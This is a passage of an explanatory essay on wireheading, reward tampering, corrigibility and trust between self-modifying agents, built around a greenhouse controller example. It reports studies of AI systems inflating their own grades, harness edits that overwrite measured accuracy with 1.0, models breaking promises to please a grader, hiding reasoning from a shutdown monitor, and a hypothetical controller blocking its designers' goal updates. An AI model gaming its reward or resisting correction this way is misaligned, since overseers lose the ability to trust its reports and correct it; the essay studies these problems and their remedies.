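| Its beliefs | Overwrite the memory that holds its estimate of the air temperature |

People call many of these things wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and neglected to eat. The term has no settled definition. Everitt and colleagues (2016) use it for subverting incoming evidence or reward, and exclude changes to the agent's own goal. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, include changes to beliefs and to the code that updates them.

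*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into two kinds. An agent can tamper with the reward function, including by misleading the people who train or update it, or it can tamper with the function's inputs. Both differ from exploiting a badly written rule, as when the controller keeps the air at 20 °C while the tomatoes die of thirst. In that case, the reward process is working correctly but measuring the wrong thing.

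### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's inputs to model sensor tampering. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program that the box uses to turn the true observation into the one the agent receives. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P · r + (1 − P), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

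P > 1 / (2 − r)

A controller that expects to earn 0.9 per hour honestly will use the box once P exceeds about 0.91. One that expects 0.5 will use it once P exceeds 0.67, so an agent that is worse at its real task will cheat at a lower P.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents also use the box. One tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, and the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If the real route takes ten steps and a faked sequence of observations takes three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128. The other tries to predict its inputs, so it programs the box to make them predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present arguments for these results, not full proofs.

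The reward agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still watch for danger. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can replace the agent's code with a program that does nothing and receives no reward. When the box fakes the reward, the agent gets 1 as long as its code survives and 0 otherwise, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

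Majha and colleagues tested such incentives on an approximation of AIXI in a simulated grid. One tile replaced the agent's reward with about 10¹⁶, and others altered the reward function or the observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes failed to find it.

### Goals about the air instead of the thermometer

Hibbard's model-based utility function, which scores the modelled state of the world, offers a remedy. The agent computes it in two steps:

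```
q₀ = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q)              over all models q
u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)          over all state histories z
```

The first step finds the model q₀ that is most probable given a prior ρ, which favours simple models, and the history h of actions and observations. The second step averages the score over the histories of hidden states that are possible under q₀.

Suppose the controller keeps the vent shut on a hot day, and its model gives a 0.3 probability that the air is in range. The hour is then worth 0.3. If the controller writes 20 °C in the log, the history records that it made this entry, so the probability stays at 0.3. Opening the vent raises the probability to 0.9, so the controller opens it. This works only because the model uses the controller's actions as well as its observations.

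Hibbard shows with two examples that such agents avoid the delusion box, but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. They can supply descriptions or pictures of what matters, and the agent looks for parts of its model that match them. If no part matches, the agent has nothing to score.

A false match is worse. Suppose the greenhouse has one thermometer, next to the heater, and the controller's model uses a single temperature variable to predict its readings. The goal's "air temperature" is matched to this variable. A lamp that warms only the thermometer raises the variable to 20 °C, so the controller counts the hour as good while the plants freeze. The model can't represent this as fooling the sensor, because it has no separate variable for the air. A goal about the air removes the motive to fool the sensor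 only if the model distinguishes the air from the thermometer and the goal is matched to the air.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the method, replies that an inaccurate model causes simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. But the thermometer error is harder to correct, because the one-variable model can predict every reading the controller gets. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that training a model to predict observations rewards it for tracking progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If there were a second thermometer across the room, the controller's model could predict the readings better by separating the two temperatures.

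An agent that scores its beliefs could also tamper with them. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it believes a room is tidy, and so overwrites the memory that stores this belief. The robot has a motive to do this if it tries to maximize the reward it will later compute from its beliefs. If it instead uses its present model to predict the state of the room and scores that prediction, it gains nothing by overwriting the memory, because the predicted room is still just as dirty.

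The same idea protects the reward function. A standard reward maximizer adds up the rewards that it will receive from whatever function is in force at the time. Under what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, an agent at step k scores all future states with the function it has now:

```
standard:  Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)        current function:  Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)
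```

Sₜ is the state at step t, and Θₜ is the reward function at that step. A later change to Θ no longer raises the score the agent computes now. As with edits to a goal file, the agent may or may not foresee that later versions of itself will follow the new function.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The proof that realistic agents make only safe edits assumes that an edit affects the world only by changing the agent's later actions. This assumption fails in the greenhouse, because the planner's computing also gives off heat. The heat gives the planner a lower expected score than the thermostat, so a realistic planner that knew this would replace itself with the thermostat. The edit serves the original goal, but it leaves the greenhouse with a program that can't plan. The assumption also fails if others can read an agent's code, since the agent might then change its goal to convince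 them that it will cooperate.

Another assumption is perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that may take any action whose expected value is within ε of the best. After t steps, the most it can have lost of the value still attainable, up to a constant factor, is

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

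With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can expect to gain from any point on is 10. At the first step, an ε of 0.1 allows a loss of 0.1. But the agent gives a loss 22 steps away only about a tenth of its full weight, so an edit that seems to lose only 0.1 at the first step can lose 1 by then. By step 45, the loss can reach the full 10. With γ = 0.99, the agent discounts less and the loss grows much more slowly, taking about 229 steps to increase tenfold instead of 22.

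This is a worst case, and it requires an agent that can make any edit at any time. It still matters because an agent that is close to perfectly rational isn't guaranteed to be close to perfectly safe. Other errors don't compound this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits on the loss from wrong beliefs about the environment and from wrong discount factors.

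Errors can still do harm without compounding. A realistic agent has to predict what an edit will do, whereas Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows. Suppose a software update would give the controller one more good hour but might corrupt its goal file. If the controller puts the chance of corruption at 1%, it values the update at 0.99 × 91 + 0.01 × 40 = 90.49 and installs it. If the true chance is 10%, the update is worth only 85.9.

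Finally, the theorem protects the goal the agent uses to evaluate its plans, which may not be the goal its designers intended. This is a practical problem for language models, because developers shape their behaviour through training and can't look up the resulting goal.

### Which goal does a trained model act on?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that tries to score well with the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards completing tasks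 while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse.

They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
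|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations with choices about things such as coding style. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

This is good evidence that the later version's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that reward was the model's final goal, since a model might also please the grader to avoid being modified. But developers might assume that such a model would protect the goal they intended, when it could be protecting a different one.

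### Experiments with self-grading and self-improvement

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control over their own reward. They first proved that if an agent can always give itself the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1 per step, then falsifying the reward is better by at least 1 − r. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles. There were three conditions:

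- In the control condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summarization, the self-grading Llama model soon received rewards of about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under self-grading and by 0.55 in the honest condition, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The link to reward explains the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation under self-grading was only about 0.20. Mistral still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to falsify its score without abandoning the task.

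The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can train a model to inflate its grades by rewarding higher numbers, but it doesn't show a model working out that it could tamper. The hedonistic controller plans its edit, which these models didn't need to do.

Self-improving agents are a test case with more ways to cheat, because they repeatedly rewrite their harness, the code that runs a language model, gives it tools and often scores the results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a large and mostly harmless edit in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the published records of several systems for edits that broke rules about scoring, records, permissions and similar matters. It flagged at least one such edit in 85% of the iterations of a system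 called ADAS, 74% for HyperAgents, 63% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 18% for AFlow.

Many of these edits survived. The final best versions of HyperAgents had an average of 5.2 flagged edits in their ancestry, and those of the Darwin Gödel Machine had 3.5. Some edits appeared within the first ten iterations and lasted through runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

These rates probably include some false findings. In tests with planted examples, Luna found 75% of the tampering but also flagged 6% of the harmless edits. The definition of tampering also ignores intent and includes problems such as incomplete records, which may not raise a score. The persistence is still worrying, because if a system keeps the versions with the best recorded scores, an edit that falsifies scores can spread even if no program planned it.

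### Protecting a goal against its designers

A realistic agent protects its goal from useful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose the designers learn that the tomatoes do better between 22 and 26 °C and prepare a new goal file. If the controller accepts the file, the air will be in the old range for only 50 hours. Blocking the network connection takes computing that overheats the greenhouse for an hour, but it keeps the air in the old range for 89 hours, so the controller blocks the connection.

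Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and two related ones. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may edit itself to stop learning, because its current goal gives it no reason to adopt a different one. A realistic agent may also remove a routine that makes it explore at random, since random actions usually lower the expected score.

Their 2019 paper compares several alternatives in a small grid world. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing a user corrects the function, and another tile lets the agent change it directly.

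| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses its current function and foresees the effect of changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores the effect of changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended function from the user | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |

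The indifference that exposed the ignorant controller to accidents is useful here because it lets people correct the agent. Designers must decide whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. The learning agent avoids this choice, but it depends on the designers' assumptions about how the user's instructions relate to what the user wants. If these assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct instruction as uninformative.

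### A goal that accepts updates

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid changes that people make through an approved channel. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, gives a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The method first gives the agent the option of refusing updates for free, then rewards it for not using that option:

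1. Add a choice to every action a: refuse any update that arrives (a₀) or accept it (a₁).
2. For every action, calculate the expected score by the original goal if the agent refuses updates. Call this Q(s, a₀), where s is the current state.
3. Give the agent this score as its reward for the action, whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. Make the agent care only about the reward for its present action, and pay that reward when it chooses the action, before it carries it out.

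For the new goal file, with a bonus of 0.1, this gives:

| Action | Score by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the connection open and refuse the update | 90 | 90 |
| Leave the connection open and accept the update | 50 | 90.1 |
| Block the connection and refuse updates | 89 | 89 |
| Block the connection and accept updates | 89 | 89.1 |

Because the controller can refuse an update without penalty, blocking the connection would only waste an hour. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The controller also gains nothing by provoking an update, because it gets the bonus if it would accept one, whether or not one arrives. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and doesn't reduce performance before the first update request, provided the original goal doesn't assign value to which goal the agent has.

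This approach improves on penalizing each way of blocking an update, because designers would have to think of every way to block one. In Hudson's experiments, agents in grid worlds accepted shutdown after the transformation. Adding a version of it to language models' prompts also made them much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

The guarantee doesn't cover ways of blocking updates that lose the agent no reward, because the transformed goal gives it no reason to avoid them. The guarantee also requires an agent that cares only about its present reward, and training might not produce one, just as it might not produce an agent with the intended goal. Because the agent scores its actions as if it will refuse every update, it doesn't prepare for the changes it accepts. The controller might spend the morning cooling the greenhouse for the old range, even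 if it knows that the new file will arrive at noon. Making the agent pass corrigibility on to its successors requires an extension of the method.

An agent can also become impossible to correct without any motive to resist. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a program that learns from both task reward and human correction, and keeps editing its own learning rule. It still accepts every correction, but the edits make each one change its behaviour less than the last. The greenhouse planner could reach the same state in a single edit by replacing itself with the thermostat, which doesn't read goal files. Any new goal files the designers sent would then have no effect.

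## Can a program trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict?

The planner could score each edit to its goal file because it could roughly predict what the edited program would do. It can't score a more capable successor this way. Suppose the planner can replace itself with a program that forecasts the weather two days further ahead and finds vent schedules the planner would never find. If the planner could work out all of those schedules beforehand, it could follow them itself and wouldn't need the successor.

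In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required that a program's reasons for trusting a smarter successor concern the successor's general properties, such as its goal and how it makes decisions, because its particular actions are unknown. They called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found it impossible to write realistically about characters much more intelligent than himself. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. People reason this way about chess programs. An amateur watching a top program play a beginner can't predict its next move but can be almost certain that it will win.

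Demski and colleagues define trust in a way that can be used in a theorem. One program trusts another, relative to a set of possible modifications, if it has no preference for making any of them when it gets the opportunity. A property tiles if programs that have it trust their later versions, so that the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. The same definition applies to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to an AI system deciding whether to interfere with the people who might change it.

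### A machine that waits for a proof

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. One part of the program, the solver, deals with the outside world. In the greenhouse, it would run the heater and the vent.
2. Another part searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and its utility function.
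3. The searcher looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

Step 3 compares switching now with continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that switching now beats waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes some such cases unavoidable.

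Some rewrites are easy to justify. If the controller replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, it needs to prove that both return the same output and that the new one takes less time. Replacing the proof searcher is harder to justify. The benefit depends on the rewrites that the new searcher will later approve, so the machine has to reason about proofs that haven't been found yet.

### The Löbian obstacle

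A simpler program shows where this reasoning fails. Its goal G is that the greenhouse never freezes. The planner takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), that the action leads to G. It must decide whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and system.

1. The planner can read the successor's code. It proves in T that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
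2. To justify building the successor, the planner has to prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G.
3. The planner doesn't know which action the successor will take. For every action a, it therefore needs to get from "T proves that a leads to G" to "a leads to G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference for an action only if it already proves that the action leads to G. The planner would have to check every action the successor might take before building it.

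Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The planner acts on proofs in T, but it can't justify building a second program that does the same. The problem arises even when the successor is no smarter than the planner, since the planner can't approve an exact copy of itself.

A program that reasons in a stronger formal system can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker one. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A planner that reasons in T₃ can build a successor that reasons in T₂, which can build one that reasons in T₁, and so on down to T₀. The program that reasons in T₀ can't approve any successor that acts on proofs. If the greenhouse controller replaced itself every hour for a hundred hours, the first version would need T₉₉. Later versions might still be faster or have better sensors,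 but each would be unable to prove some facts that the previous version could.

An endless list of systems does not solve this, even if each consists only of PA plus the claim that the next system is consistent, which is less than the planner needs. Let φ be the sentence "every system on the list is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves φ. Every system on the list includes PA, so it proves that the next system is inconsistent. It also has the next system's consistency as an axiom, so it is itself inconsistent. Thus if PA proves φ, φ is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, which makes every system on the list inconsistent and therefore useless.

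Benja Fallenstein repaired the list. The nth system assumes that the next one is consistent, provided that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, this condition holds for every n and the list never ends, but PA can't prove that it never ends, so the argument about φ fails. Each program can then trust the next on goals of the form "this never happens". This works because a system that wrongly proved that the greenhouse never freezes could also verify the calculation that ends in a freeze, so it would be inconsistent. The repair does make a greenhouse controller's trust in its successor depend on a condition about set theory, which is strange.

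### The procrastination paradox

If programs could have full confidence in each other's proofs, the result could be worse than the obstacle, as Yudkowsky showed with the procrastination paradox. Suppose the greenhouse runs forever, a new version of the controller takes over each day, and one of them has to test the fire alarm, on any day. Each version leaves the test to its successors if it can prove that the alarm will eventually be tested.

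1. Today's version knows that tomorrow's version follows the same rule.
2. So tomorrow's version will either test the alarm or have a proof that a later version will.
3. Today's version accepts its successor's proofs as true, so in both cases the alarm gets tested.
4. Today's version therefore leaves the test to tomorrow's.

Every version reasons in the same way and nobody ever tests the alarm. All of them have proved something false.

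A deadline prevents the versions from leaving the alarm test to their successors forever. On the last day there is no successor, so the last version has to do the test, and the earlier versions can safely rely on that. The shrinking sequence from T₃ to T₀ has the same effect, because a program that reasons in T₀ can't rely on a successor's proofs and must test the alarm itself. The loss of strength is therefore useful here, though it is still a serious drawback.

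### Assistants that prove and successors that act

A version of the obstacle appears even if the second program only proves theorems. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), Weaver describes a machine with an assistant that reasons in the same formal system. Suppose the assistant reports that it has proved "opening the vent is safe". The machine can infer that the sentence is provable, but not that it is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. The same problem arises without the assistant when the machine has a short proof that a longer proof exists, but the longer one would take too long to write out.

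The designers can fix both problems by changing the rule so that "A is provable" permits whatever A permits. This isn't always enough, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that "hour n is safe" is provable for every n, without being able to prove that every hour is safe.

Weaver handles all of these cases with a new predicate, "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It also gives up the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for sentences containing the new predicate. With these restrictions, the system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. If its original axioms are true, it never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The designers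 then add the rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". The machine may then act on "either A is true or A is provable", because both halves imply that A is assertible.

The machine still can't infer A from "A is provable", so the designers let it act on something weaker. This seems acceptable for an assistant, because the designers decide in advance which sentences permit which actions.

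Weaver finds it much harder to justify a successor that acts for itself, because the first machine has to endorse every judgement the second might make. The solution uses an endless series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly one more than the next. Machine number i may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over. For example, a goal is assertible twice over if "it is assertible that it is assertible that the greenhouse never freezes".

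1. The second machine acts only if the system proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over.
2. Whatever the system proves is assertible, which adds one more "it is assertible that".
3. Building the second machine therefore makes the goal assertible κ₂ + 1 times over. This is κ₁ times, exactly what the first machine's rule requires.

Ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy all of these equations at once, because they can't keep falling by one forever. But they can satisfy any finite set of the equations, so adding all of them to a consistent system doesn't create a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. The proof also assumes that the earlier results about assertibility carry over to the enlarged system. Even if they do, it's hard to say how much assurance the first machine gets from the conclusion that its goal is assertible an unspecified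 number of times over. Weaver doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a more standard solution. Two simpler options are to let the second machine think but not act, or to restrict which parts of its code a machine can rewrite.

### Logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem depends on a few conditions, so one could also try to design an agent that doesn't meet all of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. An agent is subject to the theorem if it can form self-referential sentences, believes everything its logic proves, believes what follows from its beliefs, and has positive introspection, meaning that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

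The most popular logic of knowledge, S5, meets all of these conditions and also requires that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones. A common logic of belief fails in a similar way, because it requires the agent never to believe a contradiction.

Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the principle that an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. Such an agent can know without contradiction that whatever it knows is true, but it can also believe that the vent is open without believing that it believes this. That is plausible for people but less natural for a program that can look up its own beliefs in memory.

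Dropping positive introspection doesn't help a program that acts on proofs in PA. A computer can check any proof mechanically, so whenever PA proves P, it also proves that P is provable. Ahrenbach's logics are for agents whose beliefs don't work like formal proofs, and they don't describe how such an agent would decide to build a successor.

### Does trust require an endorsement?

One objection to the Löbian obstacle accepts the mathematics but denies that it causes a problem. The planner already relies on T every time it acts on a proof, without having proved that T is sound. People also trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is reliable. If trust required such a proof, no program could trust itself, which suggests that the definition of trust is wrong. The planner could treat its successor's proofs as it treats its own.

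This works if the successor shows the planner each proof before anyone acts on it. But to delegate, the planner must decide now to let the successor act later on proofs the planner hasn't seen, and the planner's rule requires a proof that this decision leads to G. Relying on T in practice doesn't supply that proof.

The designers could change the rule so that the planner may build any successor with the same goal and the same proof system. That might be sensible, and it would build into the program the designers' judgement that T is reliable. However, the new rule wouldn't cover a successor with a different proof system, and a more capable successor may well have one. The objection is right that a system's failure to prove its own soundness is no reason to think it unsound, but this doesn't settle which successors to accept.

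### Trust as an estimate

An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need a proof that its successor will succeed. It can accept a small chance of a flaw if the expected gain is large enough, as the controller did when it installed an update that might corrupt its goal file.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Logical inductors, for their part, trust their own later probabilities. But Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong didn't show when a probabilistic agent would leave its successors alone. Their *Understanding Trust* gives some conditions under which agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT) would do so.

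An agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming only that the payoff depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. If a policy involves self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without it and scores just as well. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every action in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust another part.

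UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it comes closer to meeting the Vingean requirement. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as it did with the red and green buttons, and this would give it a good reason to change itself. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases.

### The main theorem

Suppose the planner makes one decision at dawn and another at noon. The expected number of good hours depends on both:

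| | Vent open at noon | Vent shut at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on at dawn | 92 | 80 |
| Heater off at dawn | 86 | 75 |

At dawn the planner can also modify itself. For example, it can leave the heater off and rewrite its code so that it must keep the vent shut at noon. For every such action, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

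The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action fixes exactly one other decision, and the action it forces isn't itself a self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin combined with the later action that it would have forced.
- Faith in joint argmax: if the agent supposes that it will take its part of the best combination, whatever that turns out to be, it expects at least as much as from the best specific combination.
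- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the noon action that looks best by itself is also the noon half of the best combination.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.

The proof is a chain of comparisons. For the planner that considers forcing the vent to stay shut, it goes like this:

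```
   "heater off, and force the vent to stay shut"                 75
=  "heater off", given that the vent stays shut at noon          75   (fairness)
≤  the best dawn action, given that the vent stays shut          80
≤  the best combination of dawn and noon actions                 92
≤  the best dawn action, given that the planner will take the
   noon half of the best combination, whatever that is                (faith)
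=  the best dawn action, given that the planner will take
   whatever looks best at noon                                        (coordination)
=  the best dawn action                                               (knowledge)
```

The best ordinary dawn action is therefore worth at least 92, and self-modification can't beat it. Forcing the vent open with the heater on would only tie, at 92. In the last three lines, the planner relies on how it will choose at noon without needing to know which action it will pick, as the Vingean principle requires.

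Demski and colleagues criticize their own assumption about faith. Suppose the planner has worked out that heating at dawn and opening the vent at noon is worth 92, but it isn't sure that its noon calculation will find this combination. If it merely supposes that it will take "the noon half of the best combination", it might expect only 89. The chain then breaks, and the planner has a reason to force the vent open now while it knows what to do. The assumption rules this out by requiring the planner to either know or overestimate the value of a choice it can't predict. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. This is a serious weakness because the planner finds it hard to estimate the value of a smarter successor's choices.

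They also call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect the limits can be relaxed considerably but not removed, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good when the consequences never end.

A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes the original assumption that self-modifying actions are a special class whose effects are certain. Demski explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that the new version gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and considers it an incremental improvement. It fits the greenhouse better, since running the heater could also overheat the computer.

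### Errors that vanish on average

An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to replace the assumption about faith with something an agent could learn. It first allows the agent's expectation to fall short by ε. The other steps in the chain don't magnify this error, so self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε (in the example, 92 ≤ 89 + 3).

The note then considers a bounded inductive agent, which keeps testing hypotheses that promise more reward than it expects. If the agent faces the same table of payoffs repeatedly, its average error approaches zero, but the errors may never stop. Suppose the planner falls 3 hours short on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. After 1,024 days it has made 11 errors and the average is about 0.03 hours a day, but it will make another on day 2,048. If an agent could permanently rewrite itself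 on one of those days, a single error might cause lasting harm.

The result also requires conditions on how the agent's decisions are related. In the note's example, one action yields 0.9 if a second decision is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while an alternative yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better whichever way the second decision goes. But if choosing the first action is evidence that the second decision will be bad, and choosing the alternative is evidence that it will be good, the agent values the first at 0.2 and the alternative at 0.8. The note rules this out by assuming that neither decision gives information about the other, or by a weaker condition that the agent can check.

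As a third option, the agent can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It never has to test an irreversible modification, because it can try the modification's harmless twin together with the action the modification would have forced. But an agent with only one chance can't explore, and in the greenhouse some combinations could kill all the plants.

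The note covers only modifications that fix one decision and leave the agent's beliefs alone. It leaves open the case of a successor that learns for itself and so has its own beliefs. Demski poses a similar question in his 2026 research plan, on MATS's *Abram Demski* page. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, and asks when one should trust the other.

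### When distrust is correct

The tiling theorems are attempts to find conditions under which an agent trusts its later versions. Without such conditions, an agent can be right not to trust its later versions, even if they all have the same goal. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats the versions of an agent at different times as players in a game. The versions share one reward function, and each chooses the best action given what it believes its successors will do.

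Suppose that each day the controller can follow a cautious routine worth 1, follow a better routine worth 2, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Each version follows the cautious routine if all earlier versions did, and otherwise does nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the cautious routine forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A version that switches to the better routine gets 2 today and expects nothing afterwards, so it stays cautious. Following the better routine forever would be worth 20, so the controller gets only half of what it could, even though every version acts sensibly given its beliefs and predicts its successors correctly.

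The post also gives a human example. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late, because he doesn't believe he'll work hard tomorrow even if he goes to bed early. His distrust is partly self-fulfilling, since staying up late makes him less likely to work hard.

Such examples depend on a threat that, as the post acknowledges, may not be credible. If one version did try the better routine, the next would have to carry out the threat by doing nothing, although it could earn 2 by copying its predecessor. The post conjectures that versions of an agent could coordinate through a shared self-model, or "identity", instead of calculating what the others will do, but nobody has proved this yet. Still, the example shows why Demski and colleagues had to assume action coordination. Even versions that want the same outcome and know how their successors decide can stay in a bad arrangement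 because each expects the others to stay.

### Accepting successors on tests

In practice, developers mostly choose successors by testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but replaces the proof with an experiment:

1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. All of them use the same fixed language model, but the code around it differs.
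2. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and those that have few offspring so far.
3. The chosen agent examines records of its failures and edits its own code to make a new version.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The useful edits included better tools for viewing and editing files. The archive also keeps weaker versions, because some of them lead to better ones later. A Gödel machine would reject a rewrite that made it weaker at first, unless it could prove that the later gains would make up for the loss.

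Testing meets the Vingean requirement because nobody has to predict the successor's action in any particular case. If a new controller keeps the greenhouse from freezing in all 300 rehearsals, with weather drawn at random from the conditions it will face, the designers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. This holds however clever the controller is, provided it behaves the same way in rehearsals as in the greenhouse. But small risks add up over many generations. If each of a hundred successors has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that none of them has one is about 37%.

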